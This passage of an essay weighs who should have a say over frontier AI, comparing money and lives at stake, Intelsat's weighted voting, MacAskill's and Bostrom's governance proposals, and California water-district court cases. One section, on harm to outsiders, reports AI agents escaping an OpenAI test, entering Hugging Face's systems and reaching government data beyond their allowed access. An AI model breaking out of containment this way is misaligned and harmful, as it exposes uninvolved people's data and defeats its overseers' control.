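If the frontier argument is right, a careful company at the front will use its position to make development safer, and this can be checked against how such companies behave. One test came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

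If a careful company were a month ahead of a careless one and found that its safeguards were inadequate, it would stop under the old pledge but could continue under the new policy, because a month is probably not a significant lead. The argument for having the careful company at the frontier was that it would behave differently from its rival, which matters most when the rival is close behind. If it behaves differently only when it is far ahead, bystanders benefit much less from its presence than the argument implies.

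Anthropic can reasonably answer that if it paused alone, a careless company would take the lead a month later, and the world might be no safer. A careful company can also do good without pausing, and the case of the evaluators is some evidence of this. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, says that Altman quickly endorsed Amodei's pledge and that Trump and most of the largest American technology companies then supported the idea. An advocacy group could have demanded such a pledge, but it could not have been the first to make one. However, OpenAI then delivered less than it had promised.

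The record is mixed, and even a better one would not settle who should decide. If Anthropic makes AI safer by staying at the frontier, the public has a good reason to let it stay. The public could make that choice itself and attach conditions, including one about when to pause.

### Harm to people outside the companies

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of an OpenAI test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and data. They were active there for about two and a half days, and Hugging Face says the only customer content they reached was five datasets (International Business Times UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that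 OpenAI models had also obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports an allegation that the models reached foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. Anthropic has disclosed that its own models got into outside organisations' systems during tests.

Nobody died, and the known damage at Hugging Face was small. But the company's customers and the people in those government records are involuntary stakeholders in Clarkson's sense, because they invested nothing in the tests and OpenAI ran the tests without asking them.

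Those harmed by unsafe AI testing have had to rely on someone acting for them afterwards. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, arguing that unsafe testing could hurt companies, public bodies and people online more than it benefits society. He wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, though it could count differently. No court has ruled on any of this. An OpenAI spokesman objected that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after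 the Hugging Face hack*).

That may be a fair complaint about how California treats OpenAI compared with its rivals, but it is little comfort to outsiders, who face the same danger from several companies. The lawsuit gives them an indirect say at best. Only Californians elect the state's attorney general, so an Australian whose records an agent read is in much the same position as people in the stormier countries of Stephenson's novel.

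### Comparing the spending with the lives

The companies' investment is large, but it looks smaller beside the other stakes. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year. An estimate generous to the companies would assume that all of this was for AI and that a halt would make it worthless.

On the other side, suppose continuing would add one percentage point to everyone's risk of death. This figure is illustrative, not an estimate. In a world of 8 billion people, it would mean 80 million more expected deaths. Governments often put a money value on small risks when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. If 10,000 people each want $1,000 to accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they want $10 million for one expected death. At that rate, 80 million deaths come to $800 trillion. The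 companies' $725 billion is less than 0.1% of that.

Per person, the spending comes to about $91, and each percentage point of added risk has a cost of $100,000. The spending therefore equals the cost of the risk when the added risk is about 1 in 110,000.

A figure of $10 million reflects what people in rich countries will pay for safety. People with less money can't pay as much, but that doesn't mean their lives matter less to them. Still, using lower values shows how much the result depends on the figure chosen.

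| Value of a life | One percentage point of risk for 8 billion people | Added risk that equals $725 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $800 trillion | about 1 in 110,000 |
| $1 million | $80 trillion | about 1 in 11,000 |
| $100,000 | $8 trillion | about 1 in 1,100 |

The other assumptions are rough too. No one could pay $800 trillion, which is several times what the world produces in a year, so the figure only indicates the size of the stake. A halt would not destroy all the spending, because companies could use many of the data centres for something else. But a company's stake in continuing is what it would earn from then on, as in the two-stage example, and this could exceed what it has spent. If the companies stood to lose ten times as much, $7.25 trillion, the two sides would be equal at about 1 in 11,000, valuing each life at $10 million.

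Measuring stakes in dollars also overstates the companies' share if stakes consist of flourishing. Many shareholders are well off, and losing some savings would change their lives much less than death would. Shareholders and staff are also among the 8 billion, so each has a life at stake as well as any money.

The argument from money therefore depends on how dangerous frontier AI is. Someone who thinks the next systems add a one in ten million risk of catastrophe can accept the whole calculation and still conclude that the companies have more at stake. A company that warns of a risk of one percent or more cannot accept the calculation and reach the same conclusion.

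### Benefits and replacements

Developers can object that the calculation leaves out what outsiders would gain. Suppose continuing development adds one percentage point to everyone's risk of death, but new medicines reduce it by one and a half. Everyone's risk then falls by half a point overall, and a halt would lead to more deaths.

This is a good argument for continuing, but it doesn't give the companies a larger say. At $10 million a life, half a percentage point is worth $50,000 to each person, or $400 trillion in total, so outsiders still hold more than 99.8% of the stakes. They would vote to continue, and the companies would get what they wanted without any extra votes. The companies' money would matter only if the benefits and dangers almost exactly cancelled out. The net change in a typical person's chance of survival would have to be less than about 1 in 110,000, which is unlikely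 when some people are dying of diseases that AI might cure and others are young and healthy. If half of humanity gained a percentage point and the other half lost one, the average effect would be zero, but each person would still have $100,000 at stake.

The developers also reply that a firm that stops may only make room for a less careful one. Some evidence suggests that staff and investment would move to other firms. OpenAI's staff were ready to go to Microsoft in 2023, and *Amoral Drift* predicts that employees and investors who doubt the warnings about AI may prefer companies with fewer rules and higher returns.

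If the careful firm adds one percentage point of risk and its replacement would add 1.2, the firm's departure would raise everyone's risk by 0.2 points, so outsiders should want it to stay. If the replacement would be equally dangerous, outsiders have no stake in whether the firm stops, because their risk is the same either way. This limits what they can demand of one company acting alone.

But the reply works only for decisions about one company at a time. If a legislature halts every firm within its reach, no firm there can take the place of another, and outsiders regain their full stake in the decision. Firms in other countries could continue, so a national halt would remove only part of the danger. This is a reason to make the decision more widely, with more of the affected people taking part. *Amoral Drift* likewise concludes that citizens who think the threat is serious should not leave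 it to private companies.

Every company can also claim that it must stay at the frontier because its rivals are less careful. If all six signatories of the accord believe this, at least five are wrong. Each has a financial stake in being the exception, so none is well placed to judge which company is right.

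## Votes in proportion to money: Intelsat and two proposals for AGI

If no company can fairly judge its own case for staying at the frontier, several countries could own the leading project together and vote on what it does. They would then have to decide how many votes each country gets. Intelsat, an organisation that governments founded in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite communications network, tied votes to payment. Two recent proposals for AGI do much the same. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, models his on Intelsat, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses ordinary company shares.

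### How Intelsat shared out votes

The United States had the technology and money to build the satellite network alone. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain why it didn't in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The government wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and imposing a system on everyone else would have spoiled it. It also needed other countries to host ground stations, and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a network for rich countries only. But it meant to stay in charge, and it kept the talks away from the United Nations partly because developing countries were likely to favour one vote per country.

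Under the interim terms in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), each member had a quota that fixed its share of the costs (an estimated $200 million in all), the satellites and the votes. The founders based the quotas on forecasts of international telephone traffic, which linked investment to expected use from the start. The United States made the most international calls and got about three fifths of the votes. It also gained from a rule that counted very long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii.

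MacAskill and Hadshar put the American share at 60.1% and say it could never fall below 50.5%, but these figures are slightly inconsistent. Countries that joined later could receive at most 17% between them, and the founders' quotas shrank in proportion to make room, so a share of 60.1% could have fallen as low as 49.9%. A minimum of 50.5% would require a starting share of about 61%.

With 61% of the votes, the United States could win any decision that needed only a simple majority. For fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite and the budget, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 percentage points, so the United States needed partners with at least 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so it also needed some European votes. After sixty days without agreement, the margin for some of these decisions dropped to 8.5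 points, which meant the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them indefinitely. The other members could not pass any of the fourteen kinds of decision without the United States, because they needed 73.5% and had 39%. In practice, the committee made most decisions unanimously.

A member could sometimes buy extra votes. If the network went over budget, no member had to pay more than it had first agreed to. When a member declined, others could cover its share, and those that did took over part of its quota.

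The United States got these favourable terms quickly by promising to negotiate permanent ones later, which took effect in February 1973. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), each member's share of the capital matched its measured share of the network's use, with a small minimum for members that hardly used it. A member's votes on the board of governors were proportional to the part of its investment share that came from international services and a few similar domestic ones.

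The new rules also barred any governor from casting more than 40% of the votes and divided any excess equally among the others, according to *Article IX*, the copy of the voting rules from Japan's space agency, JAXA. Suppose there were twenty governors and one represented a country with 50% of the use. The other nineteen would share the extra 10 percentage points, gaining about half a point each. This would raise a governor with 1% to about 1.5%, a much larger relative gain than going from 10% to about 10.5%.

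An important decision needed either two thirds of the votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors. With 40% of the votes, the United States could stop any proposal from passing the first way, but seventeen governors out of twenty could still pass it the second way. The United States therefore needed three allies to be sure of blocking a proposal. The members used these money-weighted votes to run the satellites, but a separate assembly, in which every government had one vote, decided on amendments to the treaty.

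Votes based on use come closer to the proportionality principle than votes based on money alone, because heavy users gain most from a good network and suffer most when a satellite fails. A country could raise its vote by sending more calls, but it then had to pay for them and contribute more capital. The extra calls also put nobody in danger. People without votes mostly cared about access and price, and the treaty protected both by charging every user the same rate for the same kind of service.

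That protection lasted only as long as rich countries wanted the system. In the 1990s, competition from fibre-optic cables forced Intelsat to cut its prices. Because it had to charge everyone the same, poor countries got the lower prices too, and rich countries lost interest in supporting it. Its members privatised it in 2001.

### MacAskill's 52%

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill proposes an "Intelsat for AGI". He calls the proposal work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. A group of countries would own the project, hire one or more companies to build AGI, and ban large training runs anywhere else without its approval. Such a project could harm outsiders far more than Intelsat could by overcharging them for telephone calls.

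The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to the supply of advanced chips. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that neither attack members nor train frontier models without permission. Half of that 10% would be divided equally among these countries and half by population. Later members, including China if it wanted to join, could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

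The 15% must be the eight countries' joint share, though MacAskill doesn't say so outright. If each country had 15%, the eight would own 120% even without the American share, and 52, 15, 10 and 23 add up to exactly 100. The eight would average just under 2% each.

A country's share of the votes can differ from its share of the equity. Voting is in proportion to equity, but companies may buy equity too, and theirs carries no votes. The more equity companies buy, the larger the American share of the votes. The 10% for countries in good standing may not carry votes either, since the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members. The American share of the votes then depends on who buys the 23%.

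| Who buys the 23% | If the 10% carries votes | If the 10% carries no votes |
|---|---|---|
| Governments buy all of it | 52% | 58% |
| Companies buy half | 59% | 66% |
| Companies buy all of it, or nobody has bought any yet | 68% | 78% |

Major decisions, such as when to release a model and what limits to put on its values, need two thirds of the votes. In the bottom row, the United States has more than that by itself, and the project would start in that position if the 23% were still unsold. MacAskill's main proposal also requires two thirds of the founders to agree, so the United States would need at least five of the other eight. But his draft treaty, in the appendix, leaves this condition out, so the United States could make major decisions alone. He could prevent this by restoring the condition, or by fixing the American vote at 52% whoever buys the shares.

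Even if governments bought everything, the founders would together hold 67%, just over two thirds, and nobody else could stop them if they agreed. The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, roughly 9% of humanity.

The reserved 10% changes this only slightly. Half of it is divided equally among countries, so if 180 qualified, each would get less than 0.03% from that half. A seat on the board requires more than 1% of the investment, so nearly all these countries would have no seat even if their equity carried votes.

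It is also unclear who could stop a training run. A safety policy for development would need two thirds of the votes, but stopping a run is not one of the major decisions, so the United States could presumably block a pause with its ordinary majority. The other founders might have to rely on physical controls. Their leaders would all have access to switches that can shut down the data centres, and half the computing power would be outside the United States. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt its models and divide them into parts that could be put back together only if six of the nine founders agreed.

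### Unjust but feasible

MacAskill calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and says he isn't happy about it. He defends it because he thinks it may be the only feasible way to get real international control over AGI. He argues that the United States dominates AI and would not join if it had to give up much power. If the talks failed, it might build AGI alone, and the other eight founders would have no votes.

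A companion note, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), adds that the gains from including everyone may be small. Going from one person in charge to a hundred million multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it only about tenfold. The note also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project.

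Counting in multiples makes sense if the aim is to include a variety of moral views, since the second billion people may hold few views that the first billion don't. But a vote also protects the person who has it. By MacAskill's count, going from one ruler to ten is as big a step as going from 800 million voters to 8 billion, though the second step gives 7.2 billion more people some power over a risk to their lives. The survey is a better reason for caution about authoritarian governments, but it doesn't justify giving democracies such as France or India no votes at the start.

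His argument against one vote per country is stronger. Under that rule, about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as many votes per person as the United States. He wants the weights fixed because a country could otherwise gain votes by increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens, which would be a self-created stake on a vast scale. But fixing the weights doesn't justify giving 4% of the world's people 52% of the votes, and he defends that share on grounds of feasibility instead.

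### Bostrom's shares

The model proposed in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) avoids most of the treaty-making. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments anywhere could buy their shares. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate the companies. It could forbid unsafe products or halt development of more advanced models until they met its standards. It would also promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom says the present situation already roughly resembles this model. He offers it for comparison with others, without strong conviction that it is best.

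Foreign governments, including rivals, could also invest, perhaps up to about 20% per country. The company could issue three classes of share that pay the same profit but carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The other two classes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and the 1,000-vote shares could go to "key parties" as founders. These numbers are illustrative, and Bostrom would ideally spread both profits and votes widely.

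With numbers like these, however, votes would hardly depend on the money invested. Suppose a company has a million shares, of which 1,000 carry 1,000 votes each and the rest carry one. The owners of the 1,000 powerful shares would have a thousandth of the company but a million votes, against 999,000 for everyone else. A country that bought 600 of those shares would own 0.06% of the company and have 30% of the votes, so a 20% limit would have to apply to votes as well as shares. A powerful share also entitles its owner to no more of the company's profits than an ordinary one, so a difference in stakes can't justify the difference in votes.

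### What the Gini comparison measures

Bostrom argues that his model is more equal than a project nationalised by the United States. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership by slightly raising the figure for wealth, 0.889, because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. He calculates 0.96 for a project that all Americans own equally and nobody else owns.

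The Gini coefficient is calculated from a curve. With people ordered from the smallest owner to the largest, the curve shows the share of the total that people own up to each point. If a fraction p of humanity owns everything in equal parts, the curve stays at zero until it reaches the owners and then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle of size p/2. The Gini coefficient is 1 minus twice that area, or 1 − p. Americans are 4.2% of humanity, so the second figure is 0.958.

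By the same rule, you would get 0.90 to 0.92 if 8 to 10% of humanity owned everything in equal shares. Bostrom's comparison is therefore between ownership by roughly 4% of people and ownership by roughly 8 to 10%, and in both cases the great majority own almost nothing. Other comparisons would give a different winner.

| Who owns the project, in equal parts | Share of humanity | Gini coefficient |
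|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 0 |
| Citizens of India | about 18% | 0.82 |
| Citizens of MacAskill's nine founding countries | about 9% | 0.91 |
| Citizens of the United States | 4.2% | 0.96 |

An Indian national project would look much more equal than worldwide share ownership, although it would exclude four fifths of humanity. If that apparent equality seems a poor reason to prefer an Indian project, the difference between 0.90 and 0.96 is also a poor reason to prefer Bostrom's proposal. MacAskill's plan would be about as equal as worldwide share ownership if every citizen of the founding countries had an equal share, but it actually gives Americans a much larger share.

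The figure of 0.90 to 0.92 also measures the inequality of shares, not votes. In the example with a million shares, suppose a handful of people own the 1,000 powerful ones and everyone else's votes are as unequal as world share ownership. That handful then holds half of all votes, which halves the area under the line and raises the Gini coefficient for votes to between 0.95 and 0.96, about the same as for the nationalised project.

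Bostrom could answer that the 0.96 figure makes nationalisation look better than it is, because citizens rarely have equal influence over a secret government programme. He points out that only a few leaders in Congress knew of the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman did not hear of it until he became president. This is a fair objection to a secret project, but his own model leaves the power to halt dangerous development with the host government, and if that is the United States, only Americans elect it. Other governments could regulate products at home, sue in some cases, apply diplomatic pressure or seize data centres on their territory, but none of these would reliably stop a training run in Texas.

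### Buying a vote on your own survival

Poor people can't afford many shares, and Bostrom accepts that people in low-income countries would have very little influence each. He calls this unfortunate but argues that they would probably have even less influence over an American government project or a privately held company. He adds that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on behalf of the poor and let them decide democratically how to vote those shares.

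That would help, but a poor country that wanted votes would have to spend money it could have used for clinics, while a rich investor would spend money he had spare. MacAskill's proposal at least gives countries in good standing some free equity. Under Bostrom's plan, someone who already faces the risk can get a vote on it only by investing, which makes her what Clarkson calls a voluntary stakeholder. A tenant would similarly have to buy land to get a vote where votes follow land value.

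Shareholders may also want to go faster than is good for other people. Suppose speeding up its work would earn a company $1,000 more per share but add a tenth of a percentage point to everyone's risk of death. At the earlier figure of $10 million per life, that added risk costs each person $10,000. Ten investors own 60 shares each, and 400 people own one share each. The large investors would each gain $60,000, so they vote to speed up, while the small ones would each gain only $1,000, so they vote against. Speeding up wins by 600 votes to 400. Together, the shareholders gain $1 million and bear $4.1 million of risk, not counting the risk to people without shares.

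The ten large investors have full stakes of $50,000 each, or $500,000 in total, and the 400 small ones have $9,000 each, or $3.6 million in total. If votes were proportional to these stakes, the small investors would win easily. Voting by shareholding goes wrong here because it is based only on the profit, which is unequal, and leaves out the danger, which is the same for everybody.

Bostrom sees an advantage in giving powerful people a financial interest in the company, because they would then oppose any attempt to confiscate it. But they would also have a reason to oppose a halt for safety, which would cost them money. When the forum LessWrong republished Bostrom's paper in August 2025, commenters raised related worries. One had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic for fear of adding to the danger. He objected that the model would legitimise a huge windfall, and extra influence,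 for founders and early investors who in his view had made the world less safe. Another warned that investors in a leading company lose money if they criticise it or lobby for regulation.

Bostrom replied that the rest of the economy doesn't generally tie financial rewards to reducing the risk of human extinction. He thinks there should be a presumption against confiscating what people earned under the existing rules, though governments could tax enormous gains more heavily. This is a reasonable defence of letting investors keep their profits, but not a reason to give them votes, because a company can pay dividends on non-voting shares.

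He gave a similar answer to a commenter who thought the profit motive might corrupt the companies, as it has in tobacco and fossil fuels. He said that government officials and heads of charities abuse their positions too, and that his model has two potential vetoes, since both the company and the host government can refuse to go ahead. Two vetoes are much better than one if they are independent. If each party blocks half of the dangerous projects regardless of what the other does, only a quarter get through. But if both want the tax revenue and the lead over foreign rivals, they will tend to allow the same dangerous projects, and if they always agree, half still get through.

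Another commenter said that most of humanity does not want superintelligence and has not consented to the risk. Bostrom answered that people alive today would probably live longer if AGI arrives than if it doesn't. Without it they have a few decades left, and with a well-behaved AGI they might have vastly more, so even a small chance of success could raise their life expectancy. The commenter would have refused odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a wonderful outcome, because the remaining chance was extinction. People can agree on the odds and still disagree about whether to take them, and a higher average life expectancy doesn't establish that any one person ought to accept. Bostrom added that his paper isn't about whether to develop AGI at all, though that is the decision in which people who would rather stop most want a vote.

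### A say that is owed and a say that is offered

Someone who thinks the United States should have 52% of the votes might mean that it deserves them because it pays the most, or that it won't join for less. MacAskill means the second, and Bostrom mostly does too when he says that his model suits the interests of those who already have power. The two claims are easy to confuse because they can lead to the same share of votes.

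Suppose a village needs a well and only one family owns a drill. The family will lend it in return for half the votes on how the village uses the water. The village may be wise to agree if it would otherwise have no water. But if a neighbour arrives with another drill before they have a deal, the village can refuse the family's terms, and the family has no grounds for complaint. If the family had deserved half the votes, it would still deserve them after the second drill arrived.

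Votes offered to secure a country's cooperation should also be no more than necessary. If the United States would join for 45%, the need for its cooperation is no reason to offer it 52%. Intelsat is some evidence that it might settle for less, since it accepted a 40% cap in 1973 and stayed, though leaving by then would have meant abandoning a working network. Nobody can be sure what share it would accept for AGI, and its negotiators have every reason to exaggerate how much it needs.

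Bargaining power doesn't depend on investment either. In MacAskill's plan, the Netherlands gets a founder's seat because it makes machines that chip factories can't do without. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips and would have a seat if money or usefulness earned one, but he excludes it from the founders so that China will be more likely to join. Kenyans' lives are as much at risk as Dutch lives, but Kenya gets no seat because it has nothing the project needs.

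Investment itself justifies some say. A country that pays 52% of the bill can fairly refuse to let others spend its money on contracts it thinks wasteful, and most of Intelsat's weighted votes were about such matters. The votes MacAskill and Bostrom propose would also help decide whether to release a system that might kill people who never invested, and paying for the system doesn't entitle anyone to decide that for them.

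Feasibility can still be a good reason to accept an unfair share for a time. MacAskill's treaty would be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat made a similar promise and kept it, but in 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink. AGI could make the leading country far stronger, and MacAskill and Hadshar concede that the United States might then be less willing to trade later influence for early control. A treaty that set a lower American share, to take effect when AGI arrives, would be safer than one that only promised talks about it.

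Even a written share depends on the promise behind it being kept. Bostrom recalls that Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full cooperation on atomic energy after the war, but the United States cut Britain off in 1946. He thinks shareholders would be safer than treaty partners, because the American constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. But that would compensate foreign shareholders only for the value of their shares, not for the loss of their votes, and people who never owned shares would get nothing.

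## A California water district where votes followed land value

The argument that votes should go to those with property at stake is much older than proposals to sell shares in AGI. In October 1647, after Parliament had defeated King Charles I in the English Civil War, members of its army met at Putney to debate who should elect future parliaments. In *Extract from the debates at the General Council of the Army, Putney*, Henry Ireton, a senior officer, argues that nobody should help choose the lawmakers without "a permanent fixed interest in this kingdom". He meant an interest that its owner could not take elsewhere, such as freehold land or the right to trade in a particular town. He thought someone who could easily leave might care less about keeping the peace. But Ireton did not want votes to grow with wealth, and he was content that a man whose land brought in forty shillings a year had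 as great a voice as one with ten thousand pounds.

Colonel Thomas Rainsborough replied that "the poorest he that is in England" has his own life to lead, just like the most powerful man, and owes no strict obedience to a government he had no voice in choosing. Many soldiers had spent their estates fighting for Parliament. Under Ireton's rule they would lose their votes along with their property, though they would still live, and might die, under the laws. Oliver Cromwell feared anarchy if men with "no interest but the interest of breathing" could vote.

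A risk of human extinction threatens that interest. The interest also passes Ireton's test fairly well, because an investor can sell his shares in an AI company but can't escape a risk to his life by moving elsewhere.

### One vote per hundred dollars

California went further than Ireton in some of its water districts, where landowners with more valuable land got more votes. One, the Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District, covered 193,000 acres of rich farmland on a lake bed that was dry in normal years and flooded in very wet ones. The district stored water, delivered it to farms, and charged the cost of its projects to the land that benefited. Only 77 people lived there, 18 of them children. Most worked for one of the four companies that farmed 85% of the land.

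According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Water District* (1973), each landowner had one vote for every $100, or fraction of $100, of assessed land value. Companies and owners who lived elsewhere could vote, but residents without land and farmers who rented their fields could not. The largest owner, the J.G. Boswell Company, had 37,825 votes. The Court compared Boswell with three small owners in a vote on two canals that cost about $2.5 million.

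| | Three small owners together | Boswell |
|---|---|---|
| Land | just under 4 acres | 61,666 acres |
| Votes | 3 | 37,825 |
| Share of the canals' cost | $46 | $817,685 |
| Cost per vote | about $15 | about $22 |

Small owners had some protection, because a project needed a majority of the landowners as well as a majority of the votes. Elections to the board of directors did not require a majority of the landowners. Boswell owned about a third of the acreage, so it had about a third of the votes if its land was of average value, yet it controlled most of the board because each of 11 divisions elected one director. Even if all the divisions were worth the same, a company could win six of them with just over half the votes in each, which is about 27% of the total.

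The district had held no general election since 1947. In the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court hearing for *Salyer Land Company v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District* (1973), a lawyer quotes the district's president telling state officials in 1967 that he had "no concern about the election", because the people who controlled the divisions had enough votes to return nearly all the same directors. The lawyer represented Salyer Land Company, another of the four big farming companies, which had sued alongside other plaintiffs, including a small landowner and Lawrence Ellison, a resident who owned no farmland.

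### Why the Court allowed it

The Supreme Court normally requires equal votes in elections to bodies with general powers of government, but six of the nine justices made an exception for the water district. Justice William Rehnquist gave two reasons. The district had a limited purpose, since it ran no schools, roads, hospitals or police. Its activities also affected landowners disproportionately, because they paid all its costs and residents paid nothing merely for living there.

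Weighting votes by land value is attractive for decisions like the one about the canals. If Boswell and the 59 adult residents had each had one vote, the residents could have made the company pay $817,685 for canals that cost them nothing. The proportionality principle would also give Boswell more votes than a resident on whether to build the canals.

Rehnquist added that the landowners might never have let the district put a charge on their land without a dominant voice in running it. MacAskill gives a similar reason for offering the United States 52% of the votes on AGI. This reasoning may explain why California had to offer landowners that much control, but it would apply equally if the district had put every resident in mortal danger.

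The residents argued that floods could destroy their homes and jobs. Rehnquist answered that flood control was only incidental to supplying water. He also thought their argument would cover too many people, since shoppers in distant cities are affected too when farmers pay more for water and food prices rise. This is a good objection to giving everyone affected an equal vote. But a shopper who pays a few cents more for tomatoes has much less at stake than a resident who might drown, and a rule that weighs stakes can treat them differently.

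Tenant farmers had a stronger claim to a vote, since landlords could pass the district's charges on to them. Rehnquist said that a tenant could bargain for his landlord's vote when he signed the lease. He also worried that large landowners would give short leases to loyal employees to create extra votes. A company could also gain votes by buying land, but that raised its share of the district's costs, which handing out leases would not have done.

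### The flood of 1969

Justice William Douglas, dissenting with two colleagues, denied that the burdens fell only on landowners. The Kern is one of four rivers that run into the lake bed, and storing its water in Buena Vista Lake had protected the basin from flooding in 1952. When another great flood was coming in 1969, the directors voted six to four to shelve a motion to have the water diverted there again. Boswell, which dominated the board, had a long lease on farmland in the Buena Vista basin, and Douglas wrote that flooding this land would have interfered with the next season's crops.

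The water covered 88,000 acres of the district. At its highest it stood 15½ feet above Ellison's home, and Salyer's lawyer told the Court that the houses would have flooded if a levee had broken.

The district's lawyer, Robert Newell, gave a different account. He said it was disputed whether Buena Vista had any duty to take the water. The motion had asked for a lawsuit that could have cost the district millions of dollars, and its own counsel had advised that it had no power to sue. He added that 66 of the 77 residents lived on high ground. The other 11 worked for farming companies, lived in company houses and would have had time to leave. When he said that those companies ran a calculated risk, one justice replied, "I suppose their life is their own, at least."

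Newell may have been right that the directors had a sound legal reason to refuse. But six of the ten directors present had ties to Boswell, and the company's lawyer had told them they could vote anyway. Boswell's votes came from its land inside the district, while the lease that Douglas thought had decided the matter was for land outside it.

Suppose that diverting the water would have saved Boswell $3 million of crops in the district but cost it $4 million at Buena Vista, while saving the other landowners $5 million. Boswell would have had a net stake of $1 million against diversion, so the others would have won easily if votes had matched stakes. But votes depended on land value, so Boswell kept all its power even though its gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Land value was therefore a poor measure even of the landowners' stakes, and it did not account for the residents' lives.

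Flooding also endangered people outside the district. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *How government and private firms shaped California's devastating floods*, the Army Corps of Engineers built an emergency levee in 1969 to save the nearby town of Corcoran. It reinforced the levee in 1983, then handed it to a new flood district funded by local property taxes. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported that when the lake returned in 2023, Kings County's supervisors voted to cut a levee on Boswell's land to give Corcoran, a town of 20,000, more time. Boswell said protecting the town was its top priority, but its president complained in Valley Voice's *Ag giant, neighbors and authorities clash as Tulare Lake refills* (2023) that in 98 years the supervisors had never told the company where to put floodwater.

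Douglas wanted everyone who might be harmed by bad flood control to have an equal vote, however much land they owned. That seems right for flood control but less so for canals, where people who paid nothing could have spent other people's money. The district could have avoided both problems by weighting votes by land value on canal decisions and counting them equally on flood control.

### A school board and an electricity supplier

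Four years before the Tulare decision, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a restriction on voting in school district elections in *Kramer v. Union Free School District No. 15* (1969). A New York law let residents of some districts vote only if they owned or rented taxable property, were married to someone who did, or had a child in a local public school. Kramer was a 31-year-old stockbroker who lived with his parents and had no children, so he could not vote. The state argued that parents and local taxpayers had the most direct interest in the schools.

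The Court left open whether a state could ever limit a vote to the people most affected, but found that this law selected them poorly. The law excluded Kramer, who paid state and federal taxes and was interested in the schools, but would have admitted an unemployed man who rented a flat, paid no such taxes and had no interest in the schools.

The two cases also put the burden of proof on different sides. In Kramer's case, the state had to show that excluding him was necessary for a compelling purpose, while in the Tulare case California only had to be able to have had a rational reason for its rule. A party that claims extra votes over a danger to other people's lives should face the stricter test, because it is easy to find a rational reason for almost any voting rule.

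In *Ball v. James* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the Tulare reasoning to a much larger body. The Salt River District in Arizona supplied water to the owners of 236,000 acres, who elected most of its directors with one vote per acre. Almost half the state's population lived within its boundaries, including many Phoenix residents. It also sold electricity to about 240,000 customers, which brought in 98% of its income. Five of the nine justices still upheld the voting rule. Justice Potter Stewart, who had dissented in Kramer's case, wrote the majority opinion.

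Stewart reasoned that the district existed to supply water and sold electricity to support that work. Its customers were simply buying a product, while the landowners had put up capital and their land secured $290 million of bonds. He said the test was whether the district affected the voters disproportionately more than the people who wanted a vote, even if the voters were not the only people affected.

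Justice Byron White replied for the four dissenters that the landowners were benefiting at the electricity customers' expense. Over ten years, income from electricity had paid about 83% of the cost of the water system. Customers had no vote on the rates, and no public agency regulated them. The subsidy averaged about $10 million a year, or roughly $42 for each of the 240,000 customers. This was a modest sum for most households, and they did get electricity for their money. But the landowners who received the subsidy could also decide its size. White added that even if landowners were more directly affected, there might be some arrangement between equal votes and no vote for anyone else.

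### Applying the test to AI

These rulings concern elections to public bodies in the United States, so they don't entitle anyone to vote on what a private AI developer does. But they suggest a reasonable condition for allocating votes by investment, which is that voters should bear nearly all the burdens of a decision, roughly in proportion to their votes.

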